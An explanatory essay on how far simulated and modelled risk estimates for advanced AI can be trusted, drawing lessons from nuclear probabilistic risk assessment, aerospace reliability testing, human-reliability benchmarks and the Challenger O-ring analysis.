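# Trusting Simulated Risk Estimates for AI Before Failures Have Been Seen: What Nuclear and Aerospace Risk Assessment Shows

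## Why a model of rare catastrophes cannot be tested in the ordinary way

Risk assessment means estimating how likely a harm is and how large it would be. For common harms, this is mostly counting. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire next year from the number of houses that burned last year. A regulator licensing a reactor needs the chance that its fuel will melt, and an AI developer about to release a new model needs the chance that the model will contribute to a disaster. Neither can rely on counting, because these events have happened rarely or never. Field data, meaning records from the real system in use, become available only after the decision.

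Nuclear and aerospace engineers responded by building risk models, which are explicit accounts of how harm could occur, how likely it is and how severe it would be. In probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the best-developed method, analysts break a disaster into chains of smaller events, usually drawn as fault trees and event trees, then estimate the probability of each event and combine the probabilities. Lawmakers now want something similar for AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) observes that the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and the commitments developers made at the 2024 Seoul summit all call for assessments of large-scale risk but leave the method largely undefined. Whatever method developers choose, someone will have to decide how much to trust the resulting estimate.

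### What a risk estimate contains

The standard definition comes from two engineering consultants. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, treat a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer is a triplet of a scenario s, its probability p and its damage x, and the risk is the whole set of triplets:

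R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

Kaplan and Garrick reject the common shorthand that risk is probability times consequence. One death every year and a thousand deaths once in a thousand years have the same product, but few people would regulate them alike. Kaplan and Garrick prefer a curve showing, for each level of damage, the probability of at least that much. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted their triplet, which defines risk by what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. But NRC staff members Siu, Stutzke and colleagues acknowledge in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (2016) that the product survives in practice because it is easy to compare with a numerical safety goal.

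By this definition, much of what AI developers publish falls short of a risk estimate. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that a score on a capability test is an input to a risk model rather than its output. A high score on a hacking benchmark does not show who would attack, which target they would pick or how much damage would follow.

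### Randomness and ignorance

A probability can express randomness or ignorance. Siu and colleagues use a pump as their example. How many times the pump will fail in its next hundred starts is a matter of chance, even for someone who knows the pump perfectly. Its underlying failure rate is a fixed quantity that nobody knows exactly. Specialists call the randomness aleatory uncertainty and the ignorance epistemic uncertainty, and only epistemic uncertainty shrinks as people learn more.

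Risk analysts often express a frequency as a probability distribution. Core damage frequency is the expected number of accidents that severely damage reactor fuel, per reactor per year of operation. Siu and colleagues give an example in which analysts are 90 percent sure that a plant's core damage frequency lies between one in a million and one in ten thousand. If the distribution is the usual bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the median is 1 in 100,000 and the mean is 2.7 in 100,000. A press release could quote either figure as the plant's risk, although the mean is nearly three times higher because the high frequencies in the distribution raise it.

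In guidance from 2017 the NRC divides ignorance further, into three kinds:

- **Parameter uncertainty** is doubt about the numbers put into a risk model whose structure is taken as given, such as the pump's failure rate.
- **Model-form uncertainty** is doubt about whether the structure and equations are right, for instance whether a formula for leakage past a pump's seals describes real seals.
- **Completeness uncertainty** is doubt about whether the risk model leaves out ways to fail.

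Published error bars tend to show parameter uncertainty because it is the easiest kind to quantify. The hardest kind to quantify is completeness uncertainty, which concerns what the model leaves out. Until around 1990, reactor analysts concentrated on plants running at full power, and the error bars on a full-power model could not reveal the risk in other operating states. A French study then showed that, under some conditions, core damage could be about as frequent while a plant was at low power or shut down.

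To account for scenarios nobody has thought of, Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding a category called "other" to the list and estimating its frequency from the fact that nothing in it has happened yet. But a record without failures supports only a modest claim about how rare they are, as the arithmetic below shows, so the "other" category can easily outweigh all the carefully calculated ones. Unforeseen scenarios are a greater worry for AI. Jackson and colleagues argue that classical PRA assumes engineers can broadly specify the failure modes in advance, and that general-purpose systems working in open-ended settings fit this assumption poorly.

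### Verification, calibration, validation and simulation

People who say they have "checked" a risk model may mean any of several things. Verification is checking that the calculation does what its designers intended: the code has no bugs and the probabilities multiply correctly. A perfectly verified model can still be wrong about the world. Validation is checking a model's outputs against the part of the world it describes. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur, so that about one in ten of the events given a 10 percent chance do happen. (Modellers also use "calibration" for tuning a model's parameters until it fits past data, which is a different activity and much easier to succeed at.)

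Testing calibration requires many forecasts and many outcomes, so a single accident provides little evidence. Siu and colleagues note that the next reactor accident would not make a PRA right by following the path it ranked as likeliest, or necessarily make it wrong by following an unlikely one.

"Simulation" also has two meanings. In a Monte Carlo simulation, an analyst has a computer draw a random value for each uncertain input of a risk model, calculate the result, and repeat this thousands of times to get a spread of answers. The other kind of simulation runs an actual AI system in an imitation of its deployment and records what it does, as OpenAI has done with models before release. Running more Monte Carlo draws shows more precisely what the analyst's assumptions imply, but adds no observations of the system. Simulated conversations do provide observations of the real AI model, although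 the surroundings may not resemble real ones.

### How much testing a small probability needs

Suppose a system has the same chance p of failing in each of n independent trials. The chance that it gets through all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Now ask how large p could be before a clean record became surprising, taking "surprising" to mean a chance below 5 percent. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So

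p ≈ 3/n.

After n trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember this rule when reading reports of operations with no complications, and said the approximation is good for n above 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without complications has shown only that the complication rate is probably below 3 percent.

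By the same formula, supporting a claimed core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year takes about 30,000 reactor-years without an accident, or 75 years for a fleet of 400 reactors. If one accident occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the fleet would need well over a century. The target for catastrophic failure conditions in civil airliners is stricter, at below one in a billion per flight hour, which takes about three billion failure-free hours to demonstrate. Such a strict target is reasonable for a large fleet. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a calculation that it leaves about a one in ten chance of a single such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. That implies about a hundred million flight hours, so demonstrating the target would take the entire working lives of thirty such fleets.

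Two papers from 1993 made this limit famous among software engineers. In one, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA calculated how long a tester would wait, on average, to see one failure in a system required to fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. The wait would be over a million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel. They also tried extrapolating from how quickly a program improves as programmers fix it. In one experimental program, removing six bugs cut the failure probability per input from 0.98 to below 0.001. On that trend, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

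Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion through Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a prior belief and revises it as evidence comes in. An observer who starts out ignorant and watches a system run for t hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another t hours without failing. Establishing a median life of a billion hours therefore takes a billion hours of failure-free operation, unless the observer starts with a strong belief that the system is reliable. Someone who wants to show a median of a million hours but will test for only a thousand must, in effect, believe the median is a million before testing begins, so the test adds almost nothing.

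The 3/n figure is the highest rate that a clean record fails to rule out. The true rate may be far lower, although the record alone cannot show that it is. The figure therefore measures how much a clean record has shown, but it is a poor input to a risk model. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism compounds when analysts combine several such bounds. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* advises analysts to be "candid" rather than conservative, because cautious bounds can backfire in later calculations. It adds that different priors meant to express ignorance can lead to conflicting advice.

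### What the bound takes for granted

Even these discouraging figures are optimistic, because the derivation assumed that p never changes, which requires the system to stay the same. When programmers repair a fault they may introduce another, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to be confident in the repair except to run the new version for a long time without failure. In effect, each repair restarts the count of failure-free operation. An AI developer who replaces a model every few months never builds up a long record for any one model.

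The conditions of use must stay the same too. Test inputs have to be a statistically fair sample of what the system will meet in service, and Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system is reliable at one site and troublesome at another. Pooling records from many machines also requires assuming that the machines are interchangeable. Siu and colleagues reject this assumption for reactors, because reactor risks depend heavily on local design and operation, and owners have made major safety improvements over the decades. So even if the industry had the 30,000 reactor-years, they would give an average over plants that no longer exist in that form.

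Faster testing helps, but less than one would hope. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system has to respond only once a month in service, and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million-year test shrinks to 16 days. They set this case aside because flight-control computers respond ten times a second or more. An AI developer is in a position much closer to the once-a-month case, because it can run many simulated conversations in parallel. Three million conversations without a failure would support a claim that the failure rate is no more than one in a million per conversation.

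The trials must still be independent, and a million variations on a few hundred scripts amount to far fewer than a million independent trials. The tests must also detect failures when they occur. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to their argument and accepted that cheap computing had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. They wrote that the doubt was now whether the test set-up and the method of judging each result could be trusted. If that method misses half of all failures, three million clean results support a claim only half as strong as they would if it caught every failure. If it always misses one particular kind of failure, the results support no claim about that kind.

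### Where else support can come from

Littlewood and Strigini also objected to readers who thought they had set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can know. What can be claimed depends on the system and the evidence about it, and direct testing is one source of evidence among several. Siu and colleagues concede that PRAs deal with accidents too rare for the assessments to be validated against accident statistics. They base their confidence on component data, reviews, and programmes that study operating experience.

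Component failure rates are the most solid part of a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Pumps and valves fail often enough to count, and NRC studies found the rates used in PRAs generally consistent with the rates in service. The weaker step is combining these rates into an estimate for the whole system. Butler and Finelli imagine redundant programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, two will fail together about once in ten billion hours. If the true rate of joint failure is once in ten million hours, a thousand times worse, a tester could run the system for a century and most likely never see it happen. A common-cause failure occurs when one cause disables several safeguards that were counted as independent, and tests of the separate parts do not expose it.

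Rival models of the same hazard, built by separate teams, give a rough idea of model-form uncertainty. If their estimates differ by a factor of a hundred, at least one is badly wrong, but they may agree only because they share an assumption. Where data are lacking, analysts use expert elicitation, a structured way to obtain probabilities from specialists and combine them. They can first score the specialists on questions with known answers. Analysts can also use near misses, or precursors, which are real events that would have become accidents if more had gone wrong. Precursors are more common than accidents, so they provide more chances to find errors in a risk model. A developer's good record with earlier products is also evidence, but weaker than the developer may think. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer who began with no opinion and then saw ten successes out of ten would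 still put the chance that the next product falls short at one in twelve.

Finally, a forecaster can test a method on more common events and then apply it to rare ones. This is probably the most natural approach for AI, where minor misbehaviour is frequent enough to count. But the forecaster needs a reason to think that rare failures arise in the same way as common ones, and the test itself cannot supply one. Butler and Finelli saw little reason to believe that a reliability model that is accurate at moderate failure rates stays accurate at very low ones. A model that is less accurate than another at moderate rates might even be more accurate at very low ones, and no feasible experiment would show whether it is.

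## How nuclear and space risk models are built, and how their parts are tested

By 1975 American commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. By the 3/n rule, that record ruled out only melt frequencies above about 1 in 70 per reactor-year. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400, estimated the frequency at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the study, which took sixty people three years and cost about four million dollars.

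Rasmussen's team drew on existing ideas and techniques. The British engineer F. R. Farmer had proposed in the early 1960s that reactor safety be based on the reliability of equipment, as a later NRC guide recounts, and the US military and NASA had been developing the techniques for about ten years. Wellock writes in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that Rasmussen could also draw on more powerful computers and a growing body of operating data. His team was the first to apply these methods on a large scale to nuclear plants, tracing accidents from the first fault to deaths among the public. The main earlier government study, from 1957, had calculated how bad an accident could be but paid little attention to how likely it was.

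There was reason to doubt that the method would work. The NRC study acknowledges that reliability calculations had generally given failure probabilities so small that they contradicted common experience. The example below shows one way a calculation can give too low a probability.

### From a first fault to core damage

Analysts begin by choosing an outcome, such as core damage, and listing the initiating events that could lead to it. Rasmussen's team sorted these into losses of coolant, such as from a burst pipe, and "transients", which are other disturbances that require a shutdown. Radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel after a shutdown, so the core can still be damaged if the heat is not removed.

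For each initiating event the analysts draw an event tree, which branches wherever a safety function could work or fail. Take an invented plant that loses its normal feedwater, the water that removes heat through the steam generators, once every ten years. Two emergency pumps can replace it, and either one is enough. If both fail, the operators can still cool the core by "bleed and feed": they open relief valves and pump water straight into the reactor's own cooling circuit. Only one path ends in core damage, the one on which both pumps fail and the operators fail too. If the pair of pumps fails once in a million demands and the operators fail once in a hundred, the frequency of that path is

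0.1 per year × 0.000001 × 0.01 = 0.000000001 per year,

or once in a billion years.

The figure for the pair of pumps comes from a fault tree, which starts from the failure ("no emergency feedwater") and works backwards through its possible causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes that are each enough on their own. Pump A might fail because its motor burns out, it has no power, or a maintenance worker left a valve shut. The analysts continue until they reach basic events, for which they have failure records. Software then reduces the tree to its minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that cause the failure, and adds up their probabilities. Some cut sets contain a single event. For example, if both pumps draw from one pipe, a shut valve on that pipe disables both, however reliable each pump is.

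Analysts also have to estimate the probability of operator errors. In the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which the psychologist Alan Swain developed at Sandia Laboratories, an analyst splits a task into steps and looks up a basic error probability for each. The analyst then adjusts it for stress, poor displays and other "performance-shaping factors", and for whether the person has already made a mistake. If a second error has probability p on its own, THERP's rule for "high dependence" raises it to (1 + p)/2 once the first error has happened, so a probability of 0.01 becomes 0.505.

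A Level 1 PRA stops at core damage. Johnson explains in *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment* that Level 2 continues to the release of radioactive material and Level 3 to the dose people receive. Rasmussen's team covered all three levels, calculating health effects for 140,000 combinations of release, weather and exposed population.

Spacecraft need some changes to this scheme, because a failure in one phase of a mission may cause damage in a later one. For the Space Shuttle, *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, by Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, attributed 14 percent of the risk of losing crew and vehicle to failures that began during re-entry. But losses that would happen during re-entry made up 53 percent of the risk, much of it from earlier damage. The model therefore had to track damage between phases and the crew's chances of finding and repairing it in orbit.

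### When two pumps share a cause

The one-in-a-million figure for the pumps assumed independence. Each pump fails on 1 start in 1,000, and 0.001 × 0.001 is 0.000001. Now suppose that a tenth of all pump failures come from a cause that disables both, such as the same botched maintenance. Write p for the failure probability of one pump and β for the shared fraction. Then

P(both fail) = βp + [(1 − β)p]² = 0.1 × 0.001 + 0.0009² ≈ 0.0001.

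The pair now fails about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often, and the frequency of the path to core damage rises from once in a billion years to once in ten million. Almost all of the 0.0001 comes from the first term. Adding a third identical pump would cut the failure rate a thousandfold if failures were independent, but it would hardly help if the shared cause disabled all three. A pump of a different design, driven by steam instead of an electric motor, might help more.

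Engineers call this the beta-factor model. Its weakness is that analysts have to estimate β from rare joint failures. Rasmussen's team often had too little data for this and instead used "bounding techniques", which are described in an appendix to the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study*. The lower bound assumes that the failures are independent, and the upper bound that they always occur together. The team took the geometric mean of the two as its central estimate. For the pumps in the example, the bounds are 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000, and the geometric mean is about 1 in 32,000. That is a reasonable compromise for someone who knows nothing about the shared causes, but it isn't based on any observed joint failures.

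The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio came close to following the path in the example one night in June 1985, when it lost its main feedwater and then its auxiliary feedwater. There were twelve separate equipment malfunctions, several of them common-cause failures, according to Wellock's history of nuclear risk as quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023). The operators could not restart the pumps from the control room, so two of them ran down to locked rooms in the basement, undid padlocks and chains, and reset the valves by hand.

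Common-cause failures also rank high in the Shuttle assessment, accounting for two of the ten largest risks. Hamlin and colleagues estimate the chance of a joint failure per mission at 1 in 5,510 for the electrical power system in orbit and 1 in 7,350 for the auxiliary power units during re-entry.

### Updating a failure rate from a few failures

Even for single components the records at one plant are thin, so analysts combine them with records from elsewhere using Bayes' theorem. Suppose that across the industry this type of pump fails on about 1 start in 1,000, but that plants differ a good deal. An analyst might express this as a beta distribution with parameters 0.5 and 499.5, which carries the same weight as having seen half a failure in 500 starts. The plant's own pump then fails once in 200 starts. For this family of distributions, updating is just addition:

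updated mean = (0.5 + 1) / (500 + 200) ≈ 0.0021.

The estimate rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 470, whereas the plant's record alone would have given 1 in 200. The new estimate is still very uncertain, with a 90 percent range from about 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 180. If the pump had started all 200 times, the estimate would have fallen to 1 in 1,400. The 3/n bound for 200 starts without a failure is 1 in 67.

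How far a failure moves the estimate depends on how much the analyst trusts the industry's record. A prior equivalent to five failures in 5,000 starts has the same mean of 1 in 1,000, but the same single failure would raise the estimate only to about 1 in 870. A reviewer who wants to know whether an estimate rests on the plant's own experience therefore needs to see the prior's weight as well as its mean.

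NASA updated the Shuttle model in this way. The estimated risk from a joint failure of the auxiliary power units nearly doubled after analysts revised the general prior and added the Shuttle's own failures. Data from landings and simulators lowered the estimated risk of crew error during re-entry from 1 in 910 to 1 in 1,220.

Once each input has a distribution, analysts can use a Monte Carlo simulation to carry the uncertainty through the trees. If two identical pumps share an uncertain failure rate, each draw should use the same value for both, because the analyst is unsure about one number that applies to both pumps. With the first prior above, before the update, the average chance that both fail independently, p², is then about 3 in a million. Drawing a separate value for each pump would give only 1 in a million. The difference comes entirely from uncertainty about the failure rate, since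 neither calculation includes a shared cause of failure.

Rasmussen's team estimated that its accident probabilities were uncertain by a factor of about five in either direction. Later reviewers judged this range too narrow.

### Testing the components and the physics

Even component records need auditing. When NASA's analysts re-examined their Shuttle data, they decided that the failure probabilities for a cracked turbine wheel in an auxiliary power unit were "unsubstantiated". With new values, a previously unranked scenario entered the top ten. The records can also come from the wrong conditions. Most of a standby pump's starts are scheduled tests, which may last minutes, while an accident could require it to run for days in a hot room.

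An event tree needs a success criterion, such as "one pump of two, started within half an hour". Failure records can't show whether one pump is enough, so analysts use a computer code that calculates flows and temperatures in the reactor. Engineers test such codes against separate experiments. For example, they built a working reactor at the Loss-of-Fluid Test facility in Idaho with about a sixtieth of the thermal power of a large commercial one. Between 1978 and 1985, they staged coolant losses in it and compared the measured temperatures with the codes' predictions.

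Heat and steam move differently in thinner pipes, so a computer code tuned to small experiments may be wrong for a full-size reactor. In the late 1980s the NRC and its contractors developed a procedure for this problem called Code Scaling, Applicability, and Uncertainty. Specialists rank the physical processes that matter most in an accident, check the code against experiments at several scales, and combine the errors into an uncertainty on the result, such as the peak fuel temperature.

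The PRA may leave out that uncertainty. Lin (2020) points out that the classical risk-informed approach does not account for whether the simulations behind it are adequate, including scaling errors and errors in the form of the model. An event tree has a branch for "cooling works" and a branch for "cooling fails". If the code underestimates how much water is needed, some of the paths labelled safe in the tree end in core damage, and the error can't be found from pump failure rates.

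### Analysts tested against one another

Analysts use judgement to choose the branches, causes and adjustments, so it matters whether different analysts would build the same model. In the 1980s the European Commission's Joint Research Centre at Ispra, Italy, ran benchmark exercises in which teams from several countries analysed the same system. One exercise covered the auxiliary feedwater system of the Paluel plant in France. In a later exercise on human error, the teams' estimates of the probability of error in the same operator tasks differed by orders of magnitude.

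Bui, Khalid and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Validation Methodology for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, report that existing studies of pipe failure check a method either against historical failures or against other methods' estimates. Here too, agreement between methods may only mean that the teams learned from the same handbook.

### Operators in the Halden simulator

The largest attempt to compare analysts' predictions about operators with how operators actually behaved took place in Norway. According to *Lessons Learned on Benchmarking from the International Human Reliability Analysis Empirical Study*, the study differed from earlier benchmarks most notably in comparing methods with data rather than with each other.

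In a full-scope control-room simulator at Halden, fourteen licensed crews each faced a burst steam-generator tube and a loss of feedwater, both in an ordinary version and in a harder one with extra faults. The crews did not know the scenarios in advance. Thirteen teams of analysts from industry, regulators and research institutes received detailed descriptions of the scenarios and produced fourteen analyses, covering fifteen ways a crew could fail. The Halden staff wrote up the crews' performance without seeing the analysts' predictions, and the assessors reviewed the predictions before they learned how the crews had done.

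In the ordinary tube rupture, all fourteen crews found and isolated the damaged steam generator. In the harder version the radiation readings that would normally identify it had failed, and seven of the fourteen crews did not complete the same task as the study defined it. *The International HRA Empirical Study* (NRC, 2014), where HRA stands for human reliability analysis, reports these main findings about the predictions:

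- Different methods gave widely different probabilities for the same failure, even though the teams had been given strict definitions.
- Several analyses were too optimistic about the hardest tasks, which are the ones most likely to matter in an accident.
- Many analyses ranked the tasks in the wrong order of difficulty. Some gave very easy and very hard tasks probabilities less than a factor of ten apart.
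- No method was consistently cautious. Regulators had often assumed that certain simple methods could serve as a safe upper bound, and the results did not support this.

Some teams identified the right difficulties but did not account for them in their probability estimates. Methods in which analysts described how a crew might go wrong often produced accounts that closely resembled what the crews did, but did not reliably give better probabilities. In the harder loss-of-feedwater scenario, two of the three water-level readings that should have prompted bleed and feed were faulty. Crews watched the level trends but were so absorbed in the procedure for restoring feedwater that they did not work out the true levels.

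Some of the analysts' predictions were also too pessimistic. Most teams applied THERP's dependence rules to crews that had started bleed and feed too late to stop the steam generators boiling dry, and predicted that these crews would probably fail again. In the simulator, every such crew started bleed and feed before the core would have been damaged. New alarms and changing conditions gave the crews another chance to recognise the problem. The dependence rules don't account for this because they are based on the same people using the same procedure.

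Fourteen crews are too few to test a small probability. If none of them fails a task, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is still about 19 percent, so the result is consistent with a true rate of either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 20. Seven failures in fourteen, however, are plainly inconsistent with a prediction of 1 in 100. So the study gives good evidence about the hard tasks and little about the easy ones. It also could not separate the effects of most methods from those of the people who applied them, because few methods had more than one team. The NRC examined consistency between analysts in a smaller American follow-up, which *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) describes as a way to confirm and expand the Halden findings.

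The hard tasks greatly affect the risk at the invented plant. If a faulty gauge raises the operators' probability of failure from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2, that path to core damage becomes fifty times more frequent, even though the pumps are as reliable as before.

### Credibility scores and Probabilistic Validation

NASA has tried to show people who use a simulation's results what evidence supports them. After the loss of the Shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, it developed a standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, which it issued in 2008. The original version scores a model from 0 to 4 on each of eight credibility factors, including verification, validation, the quality of the input data, the model's history of use and the qualifications of the people running it. On validation, a model scores 2 if it matches experiments on simple pieces of the problem, 3 if it matches experiments on the problem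 of interest, and 4 if it matches data from the real system in its real environment.

These scores stop a manager from mistaking a polished simulation for a well-tested one. They do not translate into a probability of error, and a model of a disaster that has never happened usually cannot earn a 4. Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues (2014) observe that models used in decisions normally lack observations of what they predict, because nobody would need to predict a quantity they could already observe.

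A research group at the University of Illinois has proposed another way to judge such models, which treats the uncertainty in a prediction as evidence about its validity when there are no output data to compare it with. Bui, Sakurahara and Reihani (2023) set out the theory in *Probabilistic Validation*, and Bui, Khalid and colleagues described its progress at PSAM 17, a risk-assessment conference held in Japan in 2024.

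The procedure has 14 steps. Analysts list everything that could make the simulation wrong, from its input values to its equations and numerical shortcuts, and screen out the sources that barely affect the answer. For the rest, they keep randomness and ignorance separate, carry both through the model, and update the result with whatever data exist for any part of the system. If several forms of the model are plausible, they combine the predictions. This produces a "probability box", a pair of curves that enclose the distributions the analysts consider possible. They put the box into the plant's PRA. If the resulting risk is safely within the regulator's limit, with all the uncertainty included, they accept the simulation for that purpose. Otherwise, they rank the sources of ignorance to see which new data would help most.

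Ordinary validation also ties a model's acceptance to its purpose. The National Research Council's *Model Validation and Prediction* (2012) defines validation as assessing whether the real quantity lies within some tolerance of the prediction, and says that the intended use determines the tolerance. A crude fire model may be accurate enough for a plant with a large safety margin but not for one close to the safety limit.

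A wide uncertainty band at least shows that the analysts are unsure, but a narrow one may mean either that they know a great deal or that they missed something. Bui and colleagues require the analysis to properly include all the important sources of uncertainty, but nobody can check this without output data. Their causal method for estimating model-form error when no validation data exist is still under development. In the main published case, they applied it to a fire simulation inside a hypothetical plant PRA. This shows that analysts can carry out the steps, but not how often the predictions they accept turn out to be accurate. The group is now extending the method to an AI-based fire-watch system for nuclear plants, which also lacks performance data from real plants.

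Probabilistic Validation is most convincing as a test of how wrong a simulation could be before the decision would change. It does not compare the prediction with real-world data, so it cannot replace ordinary validation.

### Why good parts do not guarantee a good whole

A PRA can be badly wrong even if every component rate is right and every physics code has passed its tests. It adds up the frequencies of many paths, so the total depends mostly on the largest. Suppose analysts correctly put 99 paths at one in a hundred million per year, but give the same figure to one more path whose true frequency is one in ten thousand per year. Their total is about a hundred times too low, even though 99 of their 100 estimates are right.

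A model can also omit an accident path altogether. Rasmussen's team conceded that it could not prove it had considered every accident sequence that mattered. It thought a serious omission unlikely, with some justification, because a large release requires melted fuel and physics limits the ways fuel can melt. This narrows the search to failures of cooling and excesses of heat, but it does not identify every way that people and equipment could cause them.

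Parts can also behave differently when they are put together. The Halden crews had the same training and the same task in both versions of the tube rupture. Every crew completed the task in the easy version, but half did not in the hard version, where an instrument had failed. An error rate measured in the easy version would have been accurate there but useless in the hard one. Probabilistic Validation has a similar gap, because its basic procedure assumes that models at the same level of a system do not feed results back into each other. Bui and colleagues are working on cases where they do, such as when a fire changes what people do and their actions change the fire.

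Some newer reactors have no emergency pumps and rely instead on passive cooling, in which water circulates because hot water rises and cold water sinks. Johnson points out that such a system will certainly operate, but that the forces driving it are weak and it may not remove enough heat. The core could then overheat with every pipe and valve intact, and a fault tree made up only of component failures would leave out this possibility.

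## The chance that the model itself has the wrong form

If the fault tree for a passively cooled reactor leaves out weak circulation, you can't tell from the error bars on the core damage frequency. Good failure records for every pipe and valve would make the error bars narrow, even if the water moved too slowly to cool the core.

Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, divides a statistical model into a structure S, such as the shape of a curve, and parameters θ, the numbers that fix the curve's position and steepness. Standard error bars express doubt about θ for a chosen S. Analysts tend to ignore doubt about S, because they search the data for the structure that fits best and then treat it as known. Draper cites an experiment in which Adams ran 114 search strategies on data that contained no real relationship. A p-value is the chance of getting a fit at least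 that good by luck, and it should average 0.5 for such data. The average was below 0.01 for every strategy that selected variables.

### The O-rings at 31°F

The Space Shuttle *Challenger* exploded shortly after take-off on 28 January 1986 because a joint on one of its booster rockets failed. Rubber O-rings sealed the six such joints, and engineers had good reason to think the rings would work less well in the cold. The night before the launch, engineers and managers discussed a forecast launch temperature of 31°F, just below freezing. The 23 earlier flights had all launched at between 53°F and 81°F. Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O‐Ring Data*, call the extrapolation from those flights to 31°F "enormous".

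In Draper's data, the primary O-ring had eroded in 7 of 138 observations (six joints on each of 23 flights). Erosion alone is not a disaster, but a ring fails if hot gas also blows past it. *Analysis of the Challenger O-Ring Failure Data* notes that two textbooks print different versions of these counts, apparently because they count slightly different things.

The usual starting point is logistic regression, which relates the chance of erosion p to the temperature t by

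p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bt)).

The analyst estimates a and b from the 138 observations, and the error bars show how far off those estimates could plausibly be. They take the shape of the curve for granted. Statisticians often use two other S-shaped curves, the probit and the complementary log-log. An analyst could also add the pressure at which technicians had tested the joints for leaks, add the square of the temperature, or leave temperature out altogether, since some people involved in the launch decision thought it had no effect. Draper fitted six such models and calculated the chance that a given joint's O-ring would erode at 31°F:

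| Model | Mean estimate at 31°F | Standard deviation | Weight given the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, complementary log-log curve | 0.97 | 0.09 | 28% |
| Temperature, logistic curve | 0.90 | 0.15 | 29% |
| Temperature, probit curve | 0.85 | 0.18 | 30% |
| Temperature and test pressure, logistic curve | 0.88 | 0.18 | 6% |
| Temperature and its square, logistic curve | 0.54 | 0.45 | 6% |
| No temperature effect | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.5% |

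The five models with a temperature effect give nearly the same estimates within the temperature range of the earlier flights, so their fit to past data could hardly distinguish them. At 31°F, their estimates range from 0.54 to 0.97. The sixth model, which has no temperature effect, has the least support from the data but the narrowest error bars, because it pools all 138 joints into a single rate.

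### Weighting the rivals

In Bayesian model averaging, the analyst keeps all the models and weights each by its probability given the data x:

p(y | x) = Σ wᵢ p(y | x, Sᵢ), with wᵢ proportional to P(Sᵢ) × P(x | Sᵢ).

Here y is the unknown quantity, P(Sᵢ) is the probability the analyst gave model i before seeing the data, and P(x | Sᵢ) is the probability of the observed data x under that model, averaged over its possible parameters. Draper gave each model a prior probability of one-sixth, and updating on the data produced the weights in the table.

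The variance of the combined estimate then splits in two. If model i has mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², and μ is the weighted average of the means, then

total variance = Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)² = 0.0338 + 0.0135 = 0.0473.

The first sum is the uncertainty within each model, which ordinary error bars show. The second is the disagreement between models, which an analyst who picks a single model sets to zero. Averaging hardly changed the estimate, which came out at 0.88, but it doubled the variance compared with the logistic model alone. More than half of the disagreement comes from the squared-temperature model, weighted at 6 percent, and another quarter from the model with no temperature effect, weighted at half a percent. The error bars therefore depend heavily on these two models, which hardly anyone would have chosen.

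For *Challenger*, the added doubt about the model's form did not change the conclusion. Draper's 90 percent range for the chance of erosion was 0.33 to 1, compared with 0.5 to 1 in an earlier analysis that used only the logistic model. In both analyses, the data available the night before the launch showed an unacceptable risk.

Draper chose which models to include. *A Conservation Law for Posterior Predictive Variance* (Dustin and Clarke, 2024) used all 24 combinations of three curves and eight sets of variables and found a variance of 0.116, about two and a half times Draper's. Treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely gives a variance of only 0.083. About 86 percent of the new variance comes from the choice of variables, 13 percent from uncertainty within the models and less than 2 percent from the choice of curve. An earlier paper, *Testing for the Important Components of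 Posterior Predictive Variance* (2022), used a statistical test and concluded that analysts could ignore the choice of curve, which is the only difference among three of Draper's six models.

Some of the increase may come from the change in calculation, because Dustin and Clarke also dropped Draper's approximations. Some of the 24 models are also hard to defend on engineering grounds, especially those that leave out temperature. Draper expected that adding models could raise the variance further, but only up to a limit, because the engineers had reason to believe that cold could only make the joints worse. An analysis that assumed little more than this still put the chance of erosion at 31°F between 0.33 and 1.

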